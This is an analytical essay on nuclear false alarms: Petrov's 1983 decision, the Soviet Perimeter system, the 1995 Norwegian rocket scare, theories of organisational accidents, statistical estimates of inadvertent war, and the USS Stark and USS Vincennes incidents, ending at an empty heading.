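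The false alarm came at a tense time. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. NATO was about to station new missiles in Western Europe, and since 1981 the KGB had been looking for signs that the West was preparing a first strike, under Operation RYaN.

*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes how a siren sounded shortly after midnight and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. The computer had registered one missile from Malmstrom and gave the report its highest reliability rating, shown on the console as a 3. It then reported four more launches, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Everyone was in shock for 15 seconds, Petrov later told the Washington Post. According to the Sun Journal, he then shouted into an intercom for his staff to sit down and get on with their work.

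Petrov next looked for a second source of evidence. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that readings from other Oko satellites matched the first warning. That is hard to reconcile with the sunlight explanation, because the glare depended on one satellite's position. If the readings did match, a fault in the satellites' shared software could explain it. Petrov's crew also tried to check visually through the satellites' telescopes, but poor weather prevented it. The ground radars detected no missiles.

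Petrov decided that the report was false less than five minutes after the alarm began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He telephoned his superiors to tell them so, then had to wait to find out whether he was right. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", but in other accounts he made the call.

### Why Petrov disbelieved the computer

Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because of the number of missiles. He had been trained to expect hundreds in an American first strike, and the screen showed five, all from one base. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer starts with even odds that an alarm is real, and that five missiles from one base would appear in 1 in 1,000 real first strikes but in half of all false alarms. That pattern is then 500 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real strike, so by Bayes' rule the probability of an attack drops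 from 50% to about 0.2%.

Petrov later said he had put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, so his decision depended on the consequences of each possible mistake. If he wrongly dismissed a real attack, the radars would detect the missiles within minutes, whereas confirming a false alarm would mean telling frightened superiors that a war had started.

His rule about numbers had weaknesses. The first minute of a huge attack could also show up as one missile, then two, then five. A small strike aimed at the Soviet leadership was also conceivable, and an enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small attacks could exploit the rule.

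Petrov and later writers also cite the lack of radar detections as evidence of a false alarm, but it should have carried very little weight five minutes into the alert, when he made his decision. If satellites gave 30 minutes' warning and radars at most 15, the radars could not have detected a real missile from Montana for about another ten minutes. After that, the lack of detections would have been strong evidence.

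Petrov also had good reason to doubt the warning because he knew the system. He had spent several weeks debugging its main computer and believed that the authorities had rushed the system into service. Chatham House reports that even the top reliability rating made him suspicious, because the system should not have been technically able to give that rating under those conditions. An officer without his background could easily have trusted the warning because of the same rating. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command who knew Petrov, thought he had not been conditioned to tick boxes and treat a computer's assessment as final.

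Petrov had an idea of what a real first strike would look like and a distrust of the new system, both of which the computer lacked. Engineers could easily have programmed a crude version of his idea of a first strike by flagging any attack of fewer than, say, 50 missiles as doubtful, and Chatham House agrees that the number of missiles could go into a warning algorithm. His distrust is harder to program, because the reliability rating could reflect only the errors that the designers had allowed for, and the failure that night was in the software that was supposed to reject reflections. Petrov did not know about that fault either, but he knew that the system was new and had been breaking down, and that faults of some kind were likely.

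Expectations can also mislead. On the night the Korean airliner was shot down, Soviet controllers had been tracking an American reconnaissance plane near the Kamchatka Peninsula. They lost it, picked up the off-course Boeing 747 on radar, and took it for the same kind of aircraft. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, which should have raised doubts, but his superiors still ordered him to fire. They expected an intruder and interpreted the evidence to fit, whereas Petrov saw evidence that did not match the overwhelming attack he expected.

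### Did he prevent a war?

Stanislav Petrov is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war after a false missile warning in 1983. Russia Matters calls a counter-strike the "natural response" to the warning, and according to Chatham House, the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation.

If Petrov had reported a real attack, his report would have gone to the headquarters of the warning system and then to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. According to Peace Magazine and Russia Matters, the computers had already alerted the General Staff automatically, though Forden and colleagues say only that this is possible. If they had, the General Staff already had the warning of five missiles, and Petrov was telling them whether to believe it.

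Chatham House suggests that a confirmed warning could have led to a preliminary command. The command would have opened the channels for a launch order but would not have fired anything. Podvig, now a senior researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told Korducki that the launch order would have come only after nuclear warheads had exploded on Soviet soil. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he said. He added that false alarms were fairly common and that the military had procedures for checking them.

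The 1972 plan was supposed to make launch on warning possible, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. Podvig argues that early warning in practice played a rather limited part in Soviet nuclear operations, and Oko's design supports him. A country that relies on launch on warning needs sensors that cover every likely launch area, but Oko was deliberately designed not to cover launches from submarines. Yet Podvig also co-wrote the 2000 article that called the incident "all but disastrous" and Petrov an unsung hero, and he told Korducki that contradicting the computer in such a rigid hierarchy took "courage and guts".

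The best reply to Podvig is that he describes what the procedures required, but frightened people may not follow them, so nobody can rule out a panicked decision. Forden and colleagues found it unclear who could authorise a launch at the time. The National Security Archive (2018) published documents showing that worries about war that autumn reached the Politburo and the General Staff, but it also stresses how little Soviet evidence is public.

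Even so, the alarm gave Soviet leaders little reason to hurry. The point of launching on warning is to use missiles before the enemy destroys them, and five American missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal. The leaders could have waited another ten minutes for the radars, which would have detected no missiles.

The evidence for the story is also thin. The incident stayed secret until the early 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, disclosed it. Votintsev independently confirms that the alarm happened, but almost everything known about what Petrov thought and why comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. The shift log cannot be used to check his account because he did not write the details down at the time, an omission that investigators pressed him hard about. Accounts of the aftermath also differ. RFE/RL reports that his superiors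 first praised him, then reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. According to a Wikipedia text reposted by RallyPoint, he said he was neither rewarded nor punished.

Petrov does not seem to have inflated his own role, which makes his testimony easier to trust. In 2004 he said that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism. He thought the inquiry wanted a scapegoat because rewarding him would have meant blaming the system's designers. He stopped a false warning from going up the chain of command with a trained officer's endorsement, in a year when that could have set off a dangerous alert. Headlines claim more than the evidence supports, since a war would have required several more people to make worse mistakes with better information than he had.

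### Perimeter

A country that waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates risks losing everyone who could give the order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to solve that problem and put it into service in 1985, so it was not in use during Petrov's false alarm in 1983. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a few insiders, above all Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces who had worked on it. Blair and the journalist David Hoffman made his account widely known, Hoffman in his book *The Dead Hand*. They describe a sequence that alternated between people and machines.

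| Step | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|
| Switch the system on in a crisis | The political leadership or the General Staff |
| Detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether links to the General Staff still work | Automatic sensors and communications equipment |
| Decide whether to fire the command rockets | A few duty officers in a deep, hardened bunker |
| Send launch orders to the surviving missiles | Automatic radio transmitters on the command rockets as they fly over the country |

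"Dead Hand" properly refers to a version of Perimeter without the bunker crew, in which computers would have ordered the retaliation alone. According to Hoffman, Soviet officials considered that version and rejected it. Western writers often use the name for Perimeter itself, which gave the system a reputation as a doomsday machine even though it involved humans at two points.

It is less certain how much the bunker crew would have contributed. Cut off underground, they would have known little except what their instruments showed, and they had instructions to follow if all the conditions were met. Their best chance to exercise judgement would have been to refuse to follow those instructions. Petrov could at least telephone his superiors and compare the warning with what he knew of American plans.

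Perimeter required ground shocks, radiation and a loss of communication with Moscow, which together were much better evidence of an attack than Oko could offer. Sunlight on clouds can look like a missile's exhaust, but it can't cause those effects. Yarynich also argued that the system made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths could wait to see whether a warning was real. That is plausible, but it depends on leaders still trusting the system during a real alert.

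### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The Norwegian foreign ministry had written to neighbouring countries, including Russia, on 21 December. The letter gave the launch site, the expected impact areas and a window from 15 January to 10 February, but the exact day depended on the weather. The letter apparently never reached the Russian radar crews. Some accounts blame the Russian foreign ministry, while the US senator Pat Roberts said the letter got lost in the mail.

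The radar at Olenegorsk, in the Russian Arctic, detected the Norwegian research rocket correctly, and the error was in classifying it. The rocket was larger than earlier Norwegian ones, used a stage from a retired American tactical missile, and looked on radar like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, and the general on duty passed the alert to the highest levels.

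Petrov's reasoning that a small number of missiles suggested a false alarm was less reassuring in this case, because Russian planners had considered an attack that would begin with a single missile. It would explode high above the country, and the electromagnetic pulse would blind the warning radars before the main strike. Oko's first-generation satellites were built to watch missile bases in the United States, so they couldn't identify the rocket. They could only help show whether a larger attack was following.

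The operators kept tracking the rocket. One officer later told the newspaper Izvestia that it was heading towards Spitsbergen, north of Norway, and that the situation called for no extraordinary action. The episode lasted minutes by most accounts, or about half an hour by the longest.

Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects competing accounts of how far up the chain of command the alert went. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his generals. The suitcase, called the Cheget, connects the president to the nuclear command system. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". The arms-control writer Joseph Cirincione wrote that he believed senior officers had advised Yeltsin to launch.

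Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, agrees that the alert activated the suitcase, but says the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews and things returned to normal within minutes. James Woolsey, who had stepped down as CIA director two weeks before the launch, told Congress in 1996 that it was "not a full strategic alert", according to the Nuclear Museum. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a research institute of the Russian defence ministry, saw no danger.

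Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He thinks it probably stopped at the warning forces' command centre, and finds it plausible that officials staged the scene with the suitcase the next day. He rated the incident's seriousness 3 out of 10. His sources knew how the system worked, but he names no witness to any staging. Yeltsin's statement is first-hand, but he had reasons to dramatise. The war in Chechnya was embarrassing the Russian army, and within days the newspaper Kommersant suggested that he wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. The officers who ran the warning system also had a motive, since the Strategic Missile Forces were trying to take it over.

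The staging theory matters less than it seems to, because Yeltsin could not have fired missiles from the suitcase even if he did open it while the rocket was in the air. Yarynich pointed out that the suitcase has no launch button and only passes on the president's permission. Military crews, starting with those at the General Staff's command posts, have to carry out the launch. Cirincione said he believed that officers urged Yeltsin to fire, but this conflicts with what Sokov, Dvorkin and Podvig say.

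Advance notice can easily prevent a false alarm from being taken seriously. In March 1980, American command posts that knew about a satellite test ignored the false attack warning it produced. The crew at Olenegorsk could have done the same if they had seen the Norwegian letter. The United States and the Soviet Union had set up centres in 1987 to exchange notices of missile launches quickly and reliably, but Norway had no such link with Russia in 1995 and, according to Chatham House, still has none.

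## What near misses can and cannot prove

Between 1960 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian officers dealt with about ten serious false alarms, and nobody launched a missile in response. Good safeguards may explain this, or people may have been lucky each time. Scholars of organisations debated the question in the 1980s and 1990s, but there are too few cases to settle it.

### Two theories of accidents

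The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, given enough time, in any technology that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, with so little slack that a fault can spread before anyone works out what it is. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

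In November 1979, test data appeared on NORAD's live nuclear warning display, and nobody could explain afterwards how it got there. A president who wanted to launch on warning would have had a few minutes to decide.

A group of researchers at Berkeley was more optimistic. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on aircraft carriers, where serious accidents are rare even though crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck under severe time pressure. High-reliability theorists credit leaders who put safety first, backup channels for communication and decisions, constant training, and rules that let the people closest to a danger act on it. They also expect such organisations to learn from near misses.

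The American warning system had some of these features, such as the separate sensor lines that helped SAC and the Pentagon recognise the November 1979 alarm as false. But a carrier crew lands aircraft all the time and finds out at once whether it did so properly, while a warning crew practises for an attack that has never come. Roberts later conceded in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units her group first studied were not necessarily representative of the organisations around them.

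### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified American files. The absence of an accidental nuclear war could not show which was right, because one side would credit the safeguards and the other would say the accident had not happened yet. So he examined the near misses and how the military responded to them.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan treats the United States as a hard test for the pessimists. He argues that the American military is highly professional and under strong civilian control, so any problems there are likely to be worse elsewhere.

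During the Cuban missile crisis, Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a scheduled test. Nobody responsible had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret a launch from a base that had just armed its missiles. At Malmstrom, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them independently, and someone altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities.

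Sagan's best example of a safety measure that could have caused a disaster comes from Thule. If SAC lost contact with the radar there, it would not know whether a line had failed or a bomb had fallen. NORAD therefore installed sensors at the base to detect a nuclear explosion, and SAC kept a B-52 carrying thermonuclear bombs circling overhead to watch the base. If the B-52 had crashed nearby and one of its bombs had detonated, the sensors would have reported an explosion and SAC would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, just as in a Soviet attack. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or SAC had imagined this. A B-52 on that mission did crash near Thule in January 1968, without a nuclear explosion. Civilian officials cancelled the airborne alert programme that year, but SAC went on planning such flights for future crises.

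The three sources agreed because one accident affected them all, which is the shared fault described in the two-sensor calculation. Sagan concludes that backups can make a system more opaque and hide such faults. He is just as sceptical that organisations learn from such incidents, because commanders have reason to blame the operator on duty, and operators who know this have reason not to report what happened. Even a strong safety culture can turn into concern for the organisation's reputation.

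Sagan did not think the officers were incompetent. At the end of his book, he writes that the military did its job with "less success than we knew" but "more success than we should have reasonably expected" (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

Todd La Porte, of the Berkeley group, replied in 1994 that Sagan was attacking a straw man. The group had described organisations that rarely fail, and had not promised that anyone could prevent every accident. Waltz argues that governments have every reason to look after their weapons, because an accidental strike would invite retaliation, and that the nuclear powers kept control even when their forces were crude and their relations at their worst. He may well be right about what leaders want, but the officers at Malmstrom acted against their leaders' wishes without the leaders hearing about it.

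Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) find one theory too pessimistic and the other too optimistic, and argue that both confuse reliability with safety. An incident in November 1979 illustrates the difference. NORAD's computers reliably passed a false warning to the other American command posts, as they were designed to do.

Sagan has the stronger case that unforeseen faults keep turning up and repairs fall short. Brown assured Carter that test data could not get out again, but it got out twice within four months. A few decades without a launch cannot settle whether the last safeguard would hold, because they are consistent with both theories. Perrow gives no date by which an accident must happen, and high-reliability theorists allow for occasional failures.

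### How little zero launches rules out

Suppose that every serious false alarm has the same chance p of ending in a launch, and that the alarms are independent. The chance of getting through n of them without a launch is then (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would make the actual result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

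p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 5 alarms the bound is about 45%, and with 10 it is about 26%. Ten alarms without a launch are therefore compatible with a one-in-four chance that a serious false alarm starts a nuclear war, but also with a one-in-a-million chance. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 alarms without a launch.

Suppose one analyst puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 per alarm and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The first would give ten alarms a 90% chance of passing without disaster, and the second would give them 99%. That outcome is only 1.1 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first, so it gives neither analyst much reason to change their mind.

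The bound also depends on what counts as an alarm.

| What counts as one trial | Trials without a launch | Upper bound per trial |
|---|---|---|
| A leader considers launching after a false warning (Yeltsin in 1995, if he did) | 1 | 95% |
| A serious alarm from 1979 to 1995, with the two of June 1980 counted as one | 4 | 53% |
| The same, with the two June alarms counted separately | 5 | 45% |
| A serious alarm since 1960, in round numbers | 10 | 26% |
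| An American missile display conference, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 2% |

The June alarms came from the same faulty chip, so counting them as independent overstates the evidence. The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because duty officers resolved nearly all of those conferences before anyone senior had to make a decision. They held about 100 a year, so a 2% chance of launch at each would mean about two launches a year.

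The true chance is probably far below 45%. The evidence for this comes from the procedures, and counting the alarms adds very little to it. For example, an alarm had to pass further conferences, and radars would soon have shown an empty sky.

### Estimates built from false-alarm data

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to put the procedures into numbers. They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a disaster down into the events that have to combine to produce it. In the simplest branch, a false warning reaches a threat assessment conference, officers promote it to a missile attack conference, and a leader decides to launch. The researchers treated false alarms as random events with a constant average rate, then ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range. The main inputs, some of them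 from the paper's *Appendix and Supplement*, were these:

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conferences | 43 to 255 a year | American figures, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | American figures, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Average time to resolve a display conference | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models |
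| Time a leader has to decide | Effectively zero to about 25 minutes | Earlier models |
| Chance that a leader launches on a false warning in calm times | 0 to 100%, average 33% | One case, the Norwegian rocket |
| The same in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% | No cases |

Barrett and colleagues treat an alarm during a crisis as a serious sign of attack if nobody resolves it in time, so decision time matters. They assume that the chance of a false alarm still being unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time it takes to resolve one. If the average is 3.5 minutes and the leader has 15, about 1 false alarm in 70 is not resolved in time. If the apparent attack is a submarine missile fired from close to the coast, the leader has effectively no time, so no false alarm is resolved in time.

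The launch probabilities in the last two rows rest on almost no evidence. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For calm times, they started from the same assumption and updated it using one case, the 1995 alarm that did not lead to a launch, which lowers the average from a half to a third. If Podvig is right that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, that case doesn't count as evidence either. Barrett and colleagues accept that inputs of this kind are probably too high, but add that the total could still be too low because their model leaves out many ways for things to go wrong.

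The estimated annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war averaged 2%, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%, or between once in 5,000 years and once in 14. If leaders would never launch in calm times, the average falls to 1%, the median to 0.3%, and the range to between 0.001% and 5%.

These figures are hard to test against history. Barrett and colleagues applied the same upper-bound formula to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and got a maximum of 8% a year, well above their own estimate. Even at 2% a year, the chance of 37 years without a war is 47%. They also note that the engineer Martin Hellman had put the annual risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1%. The agreement supports their estimate less than it appears to, because they took their crisis rate from Hellman.

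The comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. An error in the launch probability would affect both figures, so their ratio is less sensitive to it than either figure alone. The researchers advise readers to rely more on ranges and trends than on particular values.

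About half of the modelled risk comes from crises, although in the model they are rare and last 13 to 30 days. The paper quotes Bruce Blair on one reason for the danger. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and positive signs from any two justified high confidence in an attack. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so one false sensor reading could be enough to justify high confidence. Leaders would lose the protection of two independent sensors when they were most inclined to believe a warning. Most of the known false alarms happened in calmer periods, so officers' success in handling them is a poor guide to what would happen in a crisis.

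### Which alarms reach the public

The calculations also accept the list of alarms as given, though it is not a random sample. Years passed before the public learned of the false warnings of October 1962 and the Soviet alarm of 1983. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, which is why a 2013 paper uses figures from 1977 to 1983. The secrecy could bias the estimates in either direction, because hidden alarms would mean that the equipment failed more often than outsiders think, but also that officers dealt with more failures without launching.

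Fame also distorts the list of near misses. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) calls the Petrov incident the most famous near-accident involving automation, and it is famous because Petrov doubted a computer and was right. Cases in which an officer rightly trusted a computer don't become famous. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so an officer who disbelieved all of them on principle would have been right every time, and nobody knows how often good officers would dismiss a real attack.

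Lists of false alarms are also biased by survival. If a false alarm had started a full nuclear war, far fewer people would be left to compile such lists. Any list that historians can study was therefore likely to show few or no launches, whatever the risk had been.

How a fully automatic system would have acted in these cases depends on its program. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) suggests that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed protocol, possibly causing a war. In 1983, a program would have launched if it needed only Oko's warning, but not if it also required radar confirmation. In November 1979, a program that read only NORAD's display would have registered over 200 missiles, but one that compared the display with the raw sensor data could have rejected the warning at least as fast as the officers did.

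Engineers who knew that no human would check the computer's warning might also have required much stronger evidence before launch. Perimeter required actual nuclear explosions, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* reports a built-in delay of about 15 minutes to an hour before launch authority passed to the bunker crew. As far as outsiders know, no country has ever let its warning computers launch nuclear missiles on their own, so no automatic system has a record to compare with the officers'.

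## The USS Stark and the USS Vincennes, 1987–1988

Since about 1980, American warships, unlike nuclear forces, have carried weapons that can fire without a human decision. The crews of two of these ships made opposite errors in the Persian Gulf, where Iran and Iraq were attacking merchant shipping during their war. On 17 May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark missed the threat from an Iraqi jet, which hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's automatic gun never fired. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air flight 655, for a threat and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

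### What Phalanx and Aegis do

The Phalanx is a radar-controlled 20-millimetre gun. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, it fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles that come within about a mile of the ship. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that mile in about five seconds, which leaves no time for an operator to approve each burst. Besides its automatic mode, the gun has a manual mode, in which it tracks objects but does not fire until somebody intervenes, and a standby mode, in which it only warms up and searches. The crew can also put an automatic gun on "hold fire", as the Vincennes' crew had done with their one working Phalanx that day.

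Aegis runs the air defence of a whole ship. It combines a long-range radar, computers, displays and missiles with a much longer range than the Phalanx. Crews reserve its automatic mode for cruise missiles. The Vincennes fired in semi-automatic mode, so its missiles could launch only after operators had pressed a series of buttons and the captain had turned a firing key.

Crews can also give the Aegis computers standing rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. One rule on the Vincennes sent an IFF query once a minute to tracks more than five nautical miles away. Another labelled distant tracks as "assumed enemy" if they were above 55,000 feet and moving at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, far higher and faster than any ordinary airliner. But Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

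### The Stark leaves its gun on standby

An American radar plane reported the Iraqi jet at 8 p.m., when the jet was about 200 nautical miles from the Stark. Captain Glenn Brindel knew about it within minutes, but nobody was alarmed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship.

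At 9:02 the jet's radar locked on to the Stark for several seconds. A minute later an operator asked to radio a warning, and Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, who was in charge of the combat information centre, told him to wait. At 9:05 the jet, 32.5 nautical miles away, turned towards the ship, but nobody in the centre noticed. The pilot fired his first Exocet missile at 9:07. A lookout saw the launch, but the crew first took it for something on the surface. Moncrief noticed the jet's new course that same minute and sent for the captain, but nobody could find him.

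The Stark's crew first challenged the pilot by radio at 9:08, as he was firing his second missile. They armed the launchers for chaff, the metal strips that confuse a missile's radar, and switched the Phalanx to standby. The first missile hit at 9:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later. Only one warhead exploded, but unburned propellant from the other missile started a fierce fire near the crew's quarters.

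The pilot had made a classification error too. Naval Gazing (2025), a naval history blog, says he had only a radar blip to go by and apparently took the Stark for an Iranian ship. It also suggests that his aircraft was a converted Falcon 50 business jet, though the Americans had identified it as a Mirage fighter.

Brindel told reporters that he normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. This meant accepting a higher risk of failing to stop an attack, which was sensible for a ship that friendly aircraft flew past every day, provided someone was ready to switch the gun to automatic in time.

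False alarms had also weakened the Stark's other defences. The operator of the radar-warning receiver had turned off its missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater had worried that repeated false alarms might teach crews to dismiss a real one.

The 330 missions so far had passed without an attack on an American warship, so Moncrief could reasonably think one unlikely. But a radio warning took almost no effort, and he didn't need to expect an attack to send one. Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had challenged another Iraqi jet at 39 miles, turned broadside, loaded a missile on its launcher and armed its chaff; the jet never turned towards the ship.

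Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's inquiry, concluded that the Stark's systems could have defended it "if properly employed". The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that his investigators accused Brindel of "laxness". The Navy reprimanded Brindel and Moncrief, and both left the service. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, Brindel admits the watch had deficiencies but says the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised".

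Some evidence supports Brindel's complaint. In a Navy trial three days before the attack, one of the Stark's sister ships and an Aegis cruiser sometimes lost track of simulated incoming Exocets. The Stark's Phalanx was overdue for a calibration check. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* reports that one official found it troubling that the gun gave no warning, because it should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode.

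Sharp's conclusion still holds for the ship as a whole, since the crew had seven minutes between the first radar lock and the first hit. But switching the Phalanx to automatic might not have been enough, because the missiles approached near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, possibly in its blind zone. The crew would have had to turn the ship to give it a clear shot.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

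After the attack on the Stark, the Pentagon revised the rules of engagement in the Gulf, lowering the threshold for firing. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that commanders "do not have to be shot at before responding".

Most of what outsiders know about the Vincennes comes from *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team reconstructed events from the ship's data tapes, radio recordings and testimony. At 06:43 UTC the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired at the Vincennes' helicopter. Four minutes later, and 27 minutes behind schedule, flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian air force.

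| Time (UTC) | Recorded range and altitude | In the combat information centre |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 ft | Crew label the track "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders require for every track from Iran |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft | Computers change the track number from 4474 to 4131 |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 ft | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | Identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 fighter; a gun jams |
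| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | Ship asks headquarters for permission to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 ft | Captain Will Rogers holds fire; warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Late in this minute, the captain starts to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
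| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft | First missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | First missile hits |

The crew of the Vincennes reported afterwards that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots, with a military transponder code. The tapes show that it climbed steadily until the missile hit, when it was flying at 383 knots, and that it sent only a civilian code. Several crew members remembered 7,800 feet. Fogarty found that the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

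The commander at headquarters gave the Vincennes permission to fire, on condition that its crew warned the aircraft first. He had no working data link and knew only what the crew told him, so his approval added no independent evidence.

### How a climbing airliner became a descending fighter

The F-14 label probably came from a mismatch between two displays. The identification supervisor had a separate device for reading transponders, which showed replies from one patch of sky at a time. He aimed it at the airliner near the runway and did not move it for almost 90 seconds, so it kept receiving signals from the airfield after the airliner had flown on. Fogarty thinks it picked up a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal carried unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions. The crew associated the code the device received with Iranian F-14s. The main Aegis computers, which matched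 each reply to a track, correctly showed only the airliner's civilian code.

The change of track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes had labelled the airliner 4474, and the frigate USS Sides had labelled it 4131. The Vincennes' computers correctly matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. Three minutes later a British warship, HMS Manchester, used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone on the Vincennes who typed in the old number would have seen data for the wrong plane.

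The tapes show that one operator did call up 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was moving at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew later reported for the airliner, though this may be a coincidence. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had held the number 4131 at once, but a person could still have used the old number. The tapes do not record what Rogers and his two senior advisers called up on their own consoles.

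The display design made it hard to notice a false report of descent. Four large screens showed the position, course and speed of every track, but not altitude. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read a number on a small console display, remember it and check again later. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, found that the officer advising Rogers on air threats had this number in front of him and never checked it. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted them to display "ascending" or "descending".

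Meanwhile the crew were in a gun battle. Rogers thought the boats were the more immediate threat and kept his own display on them. When one gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots so that the other could fire, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks. An operator pressed the button for a guidance radar more than 20 times without result, because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed his part of the sequence. Rogers had given most of the inexperienced coordinator's job to the air-threat adviser, who also had to handle the radio to headquarters. Crist thought this arrangement had removed a check on what Rogers was told.

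The false reports of descent came mainly from a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, who repeated them at every gap in the conversation. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain how he could report the opposite of what his console showed. They suggested scenario fulfilment, which means interpreting new information to fit the attack one already expects.

The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday, and an Iranian patrol plane to the west seemed to be in position to guide an attacker. Once the petty officer believed the track was an F-14, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to match.

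Fogarty also offers a simpler explanation. The petty officer may have read out the aircraft's range, which really was falling, and listeners may have mistaken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers himself. Scenario fulfilment better explains why nobody corrected him. The record does not show which of these started the error, and the medical experts arrived only after the hearings had closed.

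### Where the investigators and critics disagree

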